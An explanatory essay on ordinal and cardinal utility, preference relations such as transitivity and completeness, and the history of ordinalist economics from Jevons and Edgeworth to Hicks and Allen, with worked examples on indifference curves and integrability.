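# Ordinal and cardinal utility, and why coherence arguments need transitive preferences

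## What do ordinal and cardinal utility mean?

In economics and decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how highly an agent ranks an option. Utility is *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so a bigger number means only that the agent ranks that option higher. Utility is *cardinal* if the sizes of the differences are meaningful too, so it makes sense to ask whether the step from tea to coffee is bigger than the step from water to tea. Economists can use ordinal utility alone to explain most of what a shopper does, while the standard theory of choice under risk uses cardinal utility. In both cases, the numbers describe a ranking the agent already has.

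### Ranking two options

Suppose Ana can order curry, pasta or soup. She would rather have the curry than the pasta, and the pasta than the soup. Each of these comparisons is a preference in the technical sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to Ana, and her brother can put soup first without contradicting her. It is comparative because it evaluates one thing relative to another, so "Ana likes soup" does not express a preference in this sense.

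Logicians usually build the whole vocabulary out of a single relation. An agent *weakly prefers* X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. Two yes-or-no questions then settle how any pair of options stands:

| Does the agent rank X at least as high as Y? | Does the agent rank Y at least as high as X? | Relation between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y |
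| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preferential gap |

Ana strictly prefers the curry to the pasta. If she ranked two dishes exactly level, she would be indifferent between them. She would have a preferential gap if she neither preferred one dish to the other nor was indifferent between them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who cannot compare an apple and an orange because their qualities are too different.

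An agent with a tie and an agent with a gap both lack a strict preference, but they can respond differently to small improvements. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-pound notes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny. But if someone cannot compare the apple with the orange, adding a penny to the apple will probably not settle the comparison. Gustafsson stipulates this as part of what a gap is. In at least some cases, an agent can make one of the options slightly better or slightly worse and still be unable to compare them. Otherwise, one could relabel every tie in an agent's ranking as a gap without having to change anything about the agent's choices.

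### Completeness, transitivity and acyclicity

A ranking is *complete* if, for every pair of options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. A complete ranking has no preferential gaps, so the gap between the apple and the orange is enough to make the agent's ranking incomplete.

Gaps can have different causes. Sometimes the agent has not thought about the comparison or lacks a relevant fact, and a little reflection would close the gap in one particular way. Sometimes the agent could settle the comparison in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. And sometimes it seems that nothing would settle it, because the options differ in ways that the agent has no common basis for comparing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Completeness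 rules out all of these gaps, even between options that the agent has no need to compare. A person who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose without ranking the other four, but her preferences are incomplete until she ranks them.

A ranking is *transitive* if, whenever the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also weakly prefers X to Z. A well-known example of a violation uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the cup before it. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee cannot taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. If her preferences were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last. But she can taste the 999 grains in the last cup, and she strictly prefers the first.

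A ranking is *acyclic* if no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. Gustafsson imagines a drinker whose preferences are cyclic. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and she prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. So she strictly prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she strictly prefers three lumps to one. A cycle needs at least three options, because the definition of strict preference rules out strictly preferring both X to Y and Y to X.

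Transitivity rules out cycles of strict preference. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Then it weakly prefers B to C and C to A, so by transitivity it weakly prefers B to A. But strictly preferring A to B means not weakly preferring B to A, so this contradicts the assumption that it strictly prefers A to B. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

Acyclic preferences need not be transitive, so acyclicity is the weaker condition. Suppose the drinker with the thousand cups strictly prefers the less sweet of two cups whenever she can taste the difference. Each of her strict preferences is then for the cup with less sugar, so no chain of them can lead back to the cup it started from. Her preferences are acyclic but still not transitive. Completeness is separate from both conditions. The two coffee drinkers can compare every pair of cups in front of them, so their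 preferences are complete even though they are not transitive.

Transitivity also explains why a penny is enough to break a tie. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B, and strictly prefers A+, which is A plus a penny, to A. It weakly prefers A+ to A and A to B, so by transitivity it weakly prefers A+ to B. This preference must be strict. If the agent also weakly preferred B to A+, then, because it weakly prefers A to B, it would weakly prefer A to A+, which contradicts its strict preference for A+. No parallel argument works for a gap, because the agent then weakly prefers neither A to B nor B to A, and transitivity needs one of those preferences to link A+ to B.

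### From a ranking to numbers

A *utility function*, usually written u, gives each option a number so that u(X) is at least as large as u(Y) exactly when the agent weakly prefers X to Y. Some rankings have no utility function. A cycle of three options, for example, would need three numbers that are each larger than the next, with the last larger than the first, which is impossible. Ana's ranking of three dishes has many utility functions. One gives the curry 3, the pasta 2 and the soup 1, and another gives them 100, 2 and 1.

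If utility is ordinal, these two lists mean the same thing, because both rank the curry above the pasta and the pasta above the soup. An ordinal utility function contains only that ranking, so the 100 could be 2.5 or a million without changing what the list means.

If utility is cardinal, the two lists represent different strengths of preference. On the first list, the steps from soup to pasta and from pasta to curry are both 1, so the person values pasta halfway between the other two dishes. On the second list, those steps are 1 and 98, so the person cares a great deal about getting the curry and hardly at all about which of the other dishes they get if they can't have it.

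A precise way to state the contrast is to ask how far one may change the numbers without changing what they represent. Narens (1981), writing on the theory of measurement, gives the answer for each kind of scale. On an ordinal scale one may apply any strictly increasing transformation, meaning any change that leaves bigger numbers bigger. Cubing 3, 2 and 1 gives 27, 8 and 1, which will do just as well. On an interval scale, which is what "cardinal" means in most discussions of utility, one may only multiply every number by the same positive constant and add the same constant to each:

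u' = au + b, with a > 0.

With a = 10 and b = 5, the list 3, 2, 1 becomes 35, 25, 15. Both steps are now 10, so they are still equal. No choice of a and b turns 3, 2, 1 into 100, 2, 1, because keeping the pasta at 2 and the soup at 1 requires a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the curry at 3.

Every permitted change to a cardinal scale preserves the ratio of one utility difference to another, because subtracting two utilities cancels b and dividing one difference by another cancels a. The philosopher John Broome writes in *Lessons from economics* that ratios of differences are significant in a cardinal utility function, while the zero and the unit are not.

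Two everyday scales show the same contrast. The finishing order of a race is ordinal. It shows who beat whom but not by how much, so a race won by a hundredth of a second produces the same list as a race won by a minute. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is cardinal. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which is a change of the permitted form. A rise from 27 to 29 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 41 to 43, and the two remain equal after conversion, at 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit each.

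Temperature also shows why ratios of cardinal utilities are not meaningful. We can't conclude that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10 degrees, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Likewise, an option with a utility of 20 is not twice as good for the agent as one with a utility of 10. A negative utility need not mean that anything bad happens, because the zero could have been set lower. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as length in metres, where the zero is fixed. Some authors also call ratio scales "cardinal", but the usual theory of cardinal utility requires only a weaker scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit.

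### Bundles, lotteries and expected utility

The options in a ranking can also be bundles or lotteries. A *bundle* is a list of quantities of goods, such as two loaves of bread and a litre of milk. In consumer theory, the options are usually bundles. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a 0.5 chance of $100, a 0.3 chance of $300 and a 0.2 chance of $200. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

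The two lists of numbers for Ana's dishes can lead to different choices when lotteries are involved. Suppose she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and a waiter offers her either the pasta for certain or a fair coin toss between the curry and the soup. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of 2, the same as the pasta, so she is indifferent. She is also indifferent with the rescaled list 35, 25, 15, since both options have an expected utility of 25. With utilities of 100, 2 and 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of 50.5 and the pasta only 2, so she chooses the coin toss, even though her ranking of the three dishes is the same as before.

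### Three meanings of "utility"

So far "utility" has meant a number that represents a ranking. The word has also had other meanings, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

One meaning of "utility" is felt satisfaction. In ordinary English the word means usefulness. Broome (1999), in *'Utility'*, traces how the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce benefit or pleasure, and how economists then began to use it for the benefit itself. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience "experienced utility" and separates it from "decision utility", the weight that an outcome has in a decision. People can report experienced utility at the time or from memory, and reports from memory contain systematic errors. *Back to Bentham?* notes that these errors can lead people to prefer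 an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. If that is right, we cannot simply infer how people feel from what they prefer.

Utility can also mean an index of preference, which is how this section has defined a utility function. In this sense, one option has greater utility than another, by definition, if and only if the agent prefers it. So someone who "maximises utility" need not be selfish or even seek pleasure. If a person strictly prefers giving her money away to keeping it, then giving it away has greater utility for her, which means only that it gets a higher number.

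Utility has also meant a quantity that one can add up across people. Economists who judge policies often write the value of a state of affairs as a function of everyone's utilities. In the utilitarian version, the function is a sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. Broome explains that the numbers in this sum must represent how well each person's life goes, whether or not wellbeing consists in feeling satisfied.

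An index of each person's preferences is not enough to add utilities across people. Suppose Ana and Ben must share one dish. Ana's utilities are 3 for the curry and 1 for the soup, while Ben's are 1 for the curry and 2 for the soup. The curry has the higher total, 4 to 3. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, which even a cardinal scale permits, the soup has the higher total, 21 to 13, although neither person's preferences have changed. Adding utilities across people requires a common unit, and no amount of information about each person's own preferences has so far supplied one.

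Broome would prefer that nobody use "utility" to mean a person's good, because "good" and "wellbeing" are available and using "utility" in two senses has led both economists and philosophers into mistakes. His advice seems sound, and in preference theory the word on its own now normally means the index.

When utility is an index rather than an amount of satisfaction, however, it depends entirely on the ranking behind it. Amounts of satisfaction are automatically ordered because they are numbers, and numbers cannot form a cycle. A person's comparisons may be incomplete or intransitive, as the fruit and the coffee show. Economists often include completeness and transitivity in their definition of a rational agent. Philosophers have tried to justify both properties, most famously with money pumps, in which a series of offers known in advance leads an agent to pay for something it could have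 kept for free. Which properties must a ranking have, and what justifies requiring them?

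## What changed when economists stopped summing satisfaction?

The nineteenth-century writers who first put utility at the centre of economics meant an amount of pleasure by it, and for them a rational person was someone who got as much of it as possible. Between the 1890s and the 1930s, economists found that they could explain what people buy using only the way people rank their options, and they stopped treating utility as a quantity. This changed what economics could say about policy. It also changed what it means to call an agent rational, from getting the most pleasure to having a consistent ranking.

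### Utility as an amount of pleasure

Bentham wanted to treat pleasures and pains as magnitudes. He held that a pleasure's value to a person depends on its intensity, its duration, its certainty and how soon it will come. In *The theory of political economy*, Jevons quoted this list with approval and built an economic theory on it. In his 1871 preface, he described economics as "a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain".

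The calculus was supposed to explain what people buy. As a person gets more of a good, its *marginal utility*, the pleasure added by one more unit, falls. A shopper does best when the last penny she spends on bread adds as much pleasure as the last penny she spends on milk, since otherwise she could gain by moving a penny from one to the other. For this argument, Jevons needed only a single person's pleasures, which he thought nobody could compare with anyone else's. He wrote that one person might feel everything a thousand times more strongly than another without our ever finding out.

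The economist Francis Edgeworth was bolder. In 1879 Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, took it as an axiom that all pleasures are measurable in common terms, even when they are of different kinds and different people feel them. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he treated all such increases as equal, whoever feels them. He took the idea from psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations grow as their causes grow. Total happiness is then a sum over people (n), time (t) and degrees of pleasure (p):

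∫∫∫ dp dt dn.

On this view, one person's hour of pleasure ten noticeable steps above zero counts as much as an hour in which ten people each feel pleasure one step above zero. In *Mathematical psychics*, Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an ideal instrument that would continually record the intensity of a person's pleasure. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes his larger aim as turning utilitarianism into an exact science based on psychophysics and evolutionary biology.

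If economists could add up people's pleasure, they could use the total to judge who should get what. Suppose two people share £100, and each gets √m units of pleasure from m pounds, so that extra money matters less the more they have. An equal split produces about 14.1 units, while giving everything to one of them produces only 10. If the second person instead gets 2√m units, the total is largest when she receives £80 and the other person £20. Edgeworth concluded more generally that people with equal capacities for pleasure should have equal means, and that people with greater capacities should have more. The second conclusion depends on knowing that one person's pleasures are twice the size of another's, which economists couldn't learn from anything either person buys.

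Historians usually call these early theories cardinal. Moscati (2011), in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, argues that this is a mistake about Jevons and about Carl Menger and Léon Walras, who founded marginal utility theory at around the same time. All three held what Moscati calls the classical view of measurement, in which measuring something means finding how many times it contains a unit, as a table might be twice as long as a metre rule. They therefore wanted a unit of utility and ratios between utilities, which is more than a cardinal scale in today's sense provides. The classical view was also the usual one in psychology and mathematics between 1870 and 1910, which Moscati says helps explain why the three kept to it even though it did not fit their own economic practice. Jevons admitted that a unit of pleasure is difficult even to conceive.

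In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, a review of Moscati's later book, Lenfant agrees that Moscati has added a lot to the history but doubts that ideas about measurement can explain it on their own. He asks for more attention to what each writer meant by utility and to how economists' views of rationality changed. Moscati's correction is still useful because, if he is right, economists gave up something stronger than cardinal utility and could later adopt cardinal numbers without going back to a unit of pleasure.

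### Dropping the quantity

The American economist Irving Fisher took the decisive step in 1892 in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, a book based on his doctoral thesis. He argued that economists did not need to settle what pleasure is or whether it motivates everything people do. They could start from a much weaker assumption: "Each individual acts as he desires." Fisher then defined equal utility by desire. Two pounds of sugar and ten yards of calico have the same utility for someone if she has no desire for one to the exclusion of the other.

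Fisher drew indifference curves, each joining bundles that a person ranks equally, and labelled each curve with an amount of utility. But his analysis of prices did not use the labels. An arrow drawn at each bundle, at right angles to the curve, can show the direction in which the person's utility rises fastest, and its length can show how fast. Fisher found that the equations for prices and purchases contain only the arrows' directions, not their lengths. Economists could therefore explain prices without comparing utilities between people, comparing one person's marginal utilities at two different bundles, or even assuming that a total utility exists, all of which Fisher called "entirely unessential".

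The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed that people's behaviour can in principle reveal their whole scale of preferences, but not one particular utility function. Most economists learned this from him, although Dimand (2023), in *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility*, gives Fisher priority. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, illustrate it by numbering successive positions on the scale 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. No behaviour could show that one list was right and the other wrong.

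Even after this result, Pareto kept using definitions that made sense only if utility was a definite quantity. He was also inconsistent about whether people can compare the sizes of two changes in utility, a question that Oskar Lange, Franz Alt and Paul Samuelson later took up. In 1915 the Russian economist Eugen Slutsky did much of the work of rebuilding the theory to fit the result, but his article was highly mathematical and few people noticed it. John Hicks and Roy Allen, at the London School of Economics, reached similar results independently. Hicks then gave the theory its first systematic treatment in *Value and Capital* (1946), first published in 1939.

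Hicks described the job as a "purge" of every concept that depended on quantities of utility. Marginal utility was removed first, because if the numbers assigned to bundles of goods are arbitrary, so is the amount that one more unit adds to them. Hicks and Allen replaced it with the *marginal rate of substitution*, the amount of one good that would exactly compensate a person for losing a small unit of another. They avoided calling this a ratio of marginal utilities because they worried that the two halves had "an almost irresistible tendency to wander apart", and that economists would soon be discussing one of them by itself again.

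### One ranking, four utility functions

A small example shows what economists removed from utility theory. Suppose a shopper has £12 to spend on bread at £1 a loaf and milk at £2 a litre, and the utility function u = xy represents her ranking of bundles of x loaves and y litres. One more loaf adds y to her utility and one more litre adds x, so her marginal rate of substitution is y/x litres of milk per loaf.

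The price of a loaf buys half a litre of milk. If a loaf is worth more than half a litre to her, she gains by buying more bread and less milk, and if it is worth less, she gains by doing the opposite. She therefore does best where y/x = 1/2, so x = 2y. Substituting this into her budget, x + 2y = 12, gives y = 3 and x = 6.

Replacing xy with its logarithm, its square, or the negative of its reciprocal leaves the ranking unchanged, because each of these increases whenever xy does for positive amounts of bread and milk.

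| Utility function | Utility of 6 loaves and 3 litres | Marginal utility of bread | Effect of more bread on it | Effect of more milk on it | Marginal rate of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 18 | y | None | Rises | y/x |
| ln x + ln y | 2.89 | 1/x | Falls | None | y/x |
| −1/(xy) | −0.056 | 1/(x²y) | Falls | Falls | y/x |
| x²y² | 324 | 2xy² | Rises | Rises | y/x |

The last column is the same in every row, so the shopper buys six loaves and three litres whichever function an economist uses. The same holds for any smooth transformation F with a positive slope, because the marginal utilities of F(u) are F′(u) times those of u, and the factor F′(u) cancels when one is divided by the other.

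The other columns change from one function to the next. The marginal utility of bread stays constant in the first row, falls in the next two as she gets more bread, and rises in the last. All four functions represent the same preferences, so diminishing marginal utility, which economists used to treat as a law, doesn't describe her preferences.

Her marginal rate of substitution, however, diminishes in every row. Take three bundles on the curve xy = 18. With three loaves and six litres, a loaf is worth two litres of milk to her. With six loaves and three litres it is worth half a litre, and with nine loaves and two litres it is worth less than a quarter. The more bread she has in place of milk, the less milk she would need in exchange for a little bread. Hicks replaced diminishing marginal utility with this principle, but he was clear that the two are not equivalent. He justified the new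 principle by its role in the theory. If the rate increased instead, a bundle at which it equalled the price ratio would be worse than the affordable bundles on either side, and nobody would choose it.

The old definition of complementary goods fails in the same way. Edgeworth and Pareto called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if more of one lowers it. By that test, bread and milk are complementary in the first and last rows of the table, unrelated in the second and competitive in the third. Hicks and Allen give the general reason. The test looks at the sign of the cross-derivative, which for a transformed function is

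F′(u)·uₓᵧ + F″(u)·uₓ·uᵧ.

The second term depends on how F curves, which is arbitrary, and it can be large enough to reverse the sign. Hicks and Allen instead define complementarity by substitution among at least three goods. Milk is complementary with tea if, when tea becomes cheaper, a person substitutes towards both tea and milk at the expense of other goods.

Some critics think that economists failed to remove cardinal utility from their theory. In *The Cardinalist Manifesto*, Andreas (2010) objects that the marginal rate of substitution is a ratio of two utilities, and that ratios make sense only on a scale with a fixed zero. But it is a ratio of two rates of change at the same point, which doesn't need a fixed zero. If the temperature rises by 2 degrees Celsius per kilometre to the north and 1 degree per kilometre to the east, it rises twice as fast to the north in Fahrenheit too. The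 marginal rate of substitution is also an amount of milk per loaf, and Hicks defined it without mentioning utility.

### What a ranking can still explain

The theory of demand did not change. An economist can use the shopper's ranking to work out her purchases at any prices and any income. She always spends half her money on each good, so if milk fell to £1 she would buy six loaves and six litres, whichever of the four functions the economist used.

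In some ways the theory improved. A fall in the price of a good makes its buyers better off, as a rise in income would, and it also makes the good cheap compared with others. Hicks and Allen separated the two effects. They measured each response as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in one thing that follows a one per cent change in another. When k is the share of income that a person spends on a good, her demand responds to its price as follows:

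price elasticity = k × (income elasticity) + (1 − k) × (elasticity of substitution).

For the shopper, k is 1/2 and both elasticities on the right are 1, so the price elasticity is 1. If bread becomes one per cent cheaper, she buys about one per cent more. The formula also covers an oddity Marshall reported, in which poor families buy less bread when its price falls. This can happen if they spend much of their income on bread, switch to better food as they grow richer, and have few close substitutes for it. The first term is then negative and can outweigh the second.

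Hicks thought economists should leave quantities of utility out of their theory, by Occam's razor, because they did not need them to explain markets. The argument concerns what a theory of demand requires. It does not show that people have no quantities of satisfaction, and Hicks did not claim that it did. He said that anyone with other grounds for believing in a measure of satisfaction could keep it, and that a utilitarian in philosophy had every right to be one in economics.

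Without such grounds, one can no longer say how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. The shopper prefers six loaves and three litres to four of each, but her purchases give no meaning to the claim that she prefers them by 12.5 per cent, even though 18 is 12.5 per cent more than 16. One also can't add up different people's utilities, but one kind of judgement about groups survives because it uses only rankings. An outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if at least one person strictly prefers it and everyone else ranks it at least as high. If Ana and Ben would both rather have the curry than go hungry, giving them the curry is a Pareto improvement. But if Ana prefers the curry and Ben prefers the soup, neither dish is a Pareto improvement on the other.

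### The dispute over welfare

Most policies, like the choice between curry and soup, benefit some people and harm others. Edgeworth, for example, proposed that a just tax should take the same amount of utility from everyone. Using this principle to defend higher rates for the rich requires comparing what money is worth to different people. Dimand concludes that the move to ordinal utility strengthened the theory of demand but weakened the foundations of welfare economics, which tries to judge whether a policy makes people better off.

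In 1927, in *A Statistical Method for Measuring “Marginal Utility”*, Fisher himself tried to measure the quantity he had shown to be unnecessary, to test whether a progressive income tax was just. He and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch looked for a class of goods whose marginal utility did not depend on how much people consumed of anything else. In the table above, that would mean choosing ln x + ln y, the only function in which milk has no effect on the marginal utility of bread. Fisher and Frisch never found a suitable class of goods, or any other way to measure utility that could show whether a tax schedule was fair.

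Edgeworth thought economists should keep measurable utility because useful theories of public finance and of settling industrial disputes depended on it. Hicks and Allen replied that nobody had to abandon those theories. Economists could build a more general theory and recover the old conclusions as a special case by adding an ethical assumption. On this view, someone may still weigh a rich person's loss against a poor person's gain, but she has to defend the weights as a moral judgement.

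The rejection of utility comparisons between people was not strictly the ordinalists' doing, though they are often blamed for it. Lionel Robbins, who led the group at the London School of Economics in which Hicks developed his ideas, is well known for attacking such comparisons, and historians commonly count him as a leading ordinalist. Andreas argues that Robbins was a cardinalist who objected only to the comparisons. That position is consistent, because even cardinal utilities need a common unit before anyone can add them up across people. Jevons had held a similar view.

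By the end of the 1930s, most economists regarded such comparisons as value judgements with no place in science. Some philosophers and economists have found this hard to believe. Narens and Luce (1983) quote one writer who argues that "A is happier than B" looks like an ordinary statement of fact, and that anyone who denies this must doubt whether other people have minds. This seems a good answer to the claim that comparisons between people are meaningless, but it doesn't help much with summing their satisfaction. Dividing the £100 required knowing how much more pleasure one person gets than the other from each extra pound, and we can be sure that A is happier than B without knowing that.

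Fisher took a more moderate view. In his 1892 book, he saw very little meaning in comparing a Fuegian's desire for a shellfish with a college conchologist's desire for the same one. But he thought people were much alike in digestion and fatigue, so statisticians might use food and manual labour as rough common standards. John Harsanyi later tried to rebuild the sum of satisfaction from preferences between lotteries.

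Andreas also complains that ordinalism made the theory of welfare useless for policy, while applied economists quietly kept measuring utility in money. This complaint has some merit. Adding up gains in pounds assumes that a pound is equally important whoever receives it. That is a comparison between people, and not an especially plausible one. Hicks and Allen were right that weighting different people's gains needs a moral argument, but economists who leave out the argument often use weights anyway.

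### Rationality without a quantity

Jevons believed that amounts of pleasure existed before anyone chose, and that the will followed the greater amount. When someone hesitated over an important choice, he thought either her estimates were changing or she could not grasp the amounts involved. He still considered the amounts definite, so a person who chose badly had misjudged them.

An ordinal utility function only describes a shopper's ranking of bundles, so it gives her no separate quantity to get right or wrong. She maximises utility when she chooses a bundle that she ranks at least as high as every other bundle she can afford. Economists therefore cannot use the theory to criticise her for wanting bread more than milk, or for wanting something that will make her miserable. They can use it to criticise choices that don't match her ranking, or a ranking that is inconsistent.

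A lot therefore depends on what counts as a consistent ranking, and the ordinalists assumed more about this than they argued for. Hicks started from the indifference map, which presupposes that a person can compare all the bundles on it and that her comparisons are consistent. When Hicks and Allen defined the marginal rate of substitution, they wrote that there must be some quantity of the second good that leaves a person exactly as well off as she was before giving up some of the first. But someone with a preferential gap may have no such quantity. She might refuse to trade a loaf for 0.3 litres of milk, gladly trade it for 0.8, and be unable to compare the loaf with any amount in between, so no single number is her marginal rate of substitution. If her preferences were cyclic, she would have no utility function to put in the table.

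If preferences reflected amounts of pleasure, they would have to be complete and transitive. Once economists dropped those amounts and kept only the ranking, they had to assume both properties. Hicks also set aside Fisher's worry that, with three or more goods, a person's local comparisons might not join up into an indifference map. Even with two goods, the map depends on transitivity, because without it two indifference curves could cross.

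## Why can indifference curves not cross?

Two different indifference curves from the same ranking cannot cross if preferences are transitive. If they crossed, they would share a bundle, and transitivity would make the consumer indifferent between every bundle on one curve and every bundle on the other, so they would be the same curve. Non-crossing therefore follows from transitivity and is not an extra assumption about shoppers, though textbooks often list it beside properties such as a downward slope.

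### A proof with three bundles

Suppose a shopper compares three bundles of bread and milk. A is four loaves and four litres, B is two loaves and eight litres, and C is three loaves and nine litres. Suppose also that one of her indifference curves passes through A and B and another passes through A and C, so the curves meet at A.

| Step | Statement | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is indifferent between A and B | One curve joins them |
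| 2 | She is indifferent between A and C | The other curve joins them |
| 3 | She weakly prefers B to A | Step 1 and the definition of indifference |
| 4 | She weakly prefers A to C | Step 2 and the definition of indifference |
| 5 | She weakly prefers B to C | Steps 3 and 4 and transitivity |
| 6 | She strictly prefers C to B | More is better: C has an extra loaf and an extra litre |
| 7 | She does not weakly prefer B to C | Step 6 and the definition of strict preference |

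Steps 5 and 7 contradict each other. If the shopper has these two curves and wants more of both goods, her preferences are not transitive. The proof doesn't assume completeness, so someone with preferential gaps elsewhere in her ranking can't have crossing curves either.

The proof uses "more is better" only to expose the contradiction, by picking out two bundles that she clearly doesn't rank level. A more general version relies on transitivity without assuming that more is better. Call all the bundles that a person ranks level with P the indifference class of P. Suppose the classes of P and Q share a bundle R, and take any other bundle S from the class of P. She ranks S level with P, P level with R, and R level with Q, so by transitivity she ranks S level with Q. Everything in the class of P is therefore in the class of Q, and the same argument works in reverse, so the two classes are the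 same.

### When more is not better

Without the assumption that more is better, indifference curves can have odd shapes. A person who counts only whole loaves and ignores milk is indifferent between all bundles with at least two loaves but fewer than three, so her "curve" is a thick band. Someone else might want exactly four loaves and four litres of milk, and rank every other bundle by its distance from that ideal. Her indifference curves are circles around (4, 4). The bundles (1, 4) and (4, 7) lie on the same circle, although the second has three more loaves and three more litres. In both cases, different indifference curves still have no bundles in common.

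A single indifference class can cross itself. If the utility function (x − 4)(y − 4) represents someone's ranking of bundles of x loaves and y litres, every bundle with exactly four loaves or exactly four litres has a utility of zero. On a graph, those bundles form a cross. It looks like two crossing curves, but the person is indifferent between all the bundles on both lines, so they belong to the same class. Similarly, contour lines on a map can meet at a mountain pass because they mark the same height.

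Preferences can be intransitive even when indifference curves never cross. A shopper could have three indifference curves that share no bundles, and strictly prefer any bundle on the first to any on the second, any on the second to any on the third, and any on the third to any on the first. Her preferences would then be cyclic, and so not transitive.

The crossing curves through A, B and C involve two ties and one strict preference, for C over B. A single strict preference can't form a cycle. The shopper's preferences are therefore acyclic, though not transitive, like those of the drinker with the thousand cups of coffee. She can choose sensibly among the three bundles by taking A or C, since she strictly prefers nothing to either. An argument that shows only that cyclic preferences are irrational doesn't apply to her, and a money pump would first have to turn her ties into strict preferences,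 perhaps by adding small bonuses.

### Building curves from slopes

So far the curves have come from a ranking of whole bundles. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, Hicks and Allen (1934) instead assumed only that a person has definite marginal rates of substitution at each bundle, and asked whether these local rates can be combined into an indifference map. Economists call this the problem of *integrability*.

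With two goods, the rates always join up. Write x for loaves, y for litres of milk, and R for the number of loaves that would just make up for a litre. A small trade leaves the shopper level if

dx + R dy = 0.

This equation gives one slope at each bundle, and if the slopes change smoothly, exactly one curve through each bundle follows them.

With three goods there is more room to move. Write z for boxes of eggs and S for the number of loaves that would make up for a box. The equation becomes

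dx + R dy + S dz = 0,

and the shopper can now move in many level directions from the same bundle. Hicks and Allen wrote that such an equation is "not always, or even usually" integrable. The rates join up into indifference surfaces only if

∂R/∂z − ∂S/∂y + R·∂S/∂x − S·∂R/∂x = 0.

The first two terms compare how much an extra box of eggs changes the value of milk with how much an extra litre of milk changes the value of eggs. The other terms adjust for the loaves she gives up or gains along the way.

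A simple example fails this condition. Suppose a litre of milk is always worth one loaf to the shopper, while a box of eggs is worth as many loaves as she has litres of milk, because she wants both for pancakes. Then R = 1 and S = y, and the left-hand side is −1. She makes four trades, each at her own rate:

| Trade | Loaves | Litres | Boxes of eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| One loaf for a litre | 9 | 2 | 1 |
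| Two loaves for a box of eggs | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| A litre for one loaf | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| A box of eggs for one loaf | 9 | 1 | 1 |

She has lost a loaf and gained nothing, although no step seemed to make her worse off. If she makes the trades in the opposite order, she ends with eleven loaves. If she is really indifferent between each bundle and the next, transitivity implies that she is indifferent between ten loaves and nine, with the same milk and eggs. But she strictly prefers ten, so we get the same contradiction as with the crossing curves. This can't happen with two goods, because only one path of trades that leave her indifferent runs through each bundle, and she can return only by retracing it.

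In the first part of their article, Hicks and Allen called the integrability result "of doubtful economic significance", while conceding that it fascinated mathematical economists. They had some reason for this view, since they could calculate how a shopper's purchases of three goods respond to prices and income whether or not her marginal rates of substitution form consistent indifference surfaces.

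Integrability does add a kind of symmetry. Setting aside the effect of a lower price making a shopper better off, if cheaper eggs lead her to substitute towards milk, cheaper milk must also lead her to substitute towards eggs. Without integrability, the two responses can go in opposite directions. Allen also thought people whose rates of substitution aren't integrable needed a different description, so he said they had a "complex" of preferences and kept the word "scale" for cases where the comparisons form an order.

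Forty years later, Shafer proved in *The Nontransitive Consumer* (1974) that a consistent theory of demand is possible without transitivity. He represented a class of nontransitive preferences by a continuous numerical function and found the consumer's purchases by solving a constrained maximization problem. The function has to take bundles in pairs, because an ordinary utility function, which gives each bundle one number, would put the bundles in a transitive order.

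These results weaken one defence of transitivity, that economists need it to explain what people buy. But if the pancake shopper's preferences are intransitive, economists still lose any single scale for judging whether a series of trades has made her better off.

### From Pareto to Samuelson

In a 1906 review, the mathematician Vito Volterra pointed out that Pareto had wrongly assumed that the rates at which a person would trade three or more goods always combine into indifference surfaces. Pareto accepted the criticism and developed a theory of "open cycles", in which the path a person takes to a bundle matters. He connected this path with the order in which people consume things. Someone may enjoy soup followed by cake more than cake followed by soup, although the bundle is the same.

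Hicks and Allen found the theory "mysterious", and it doesn't show that anyone has intransitive preferences. If the order matters to someone, the two meals are different options, and she can rank meals transitively. Pareto's example shows only that a list of quantities can leave out something she cares about.

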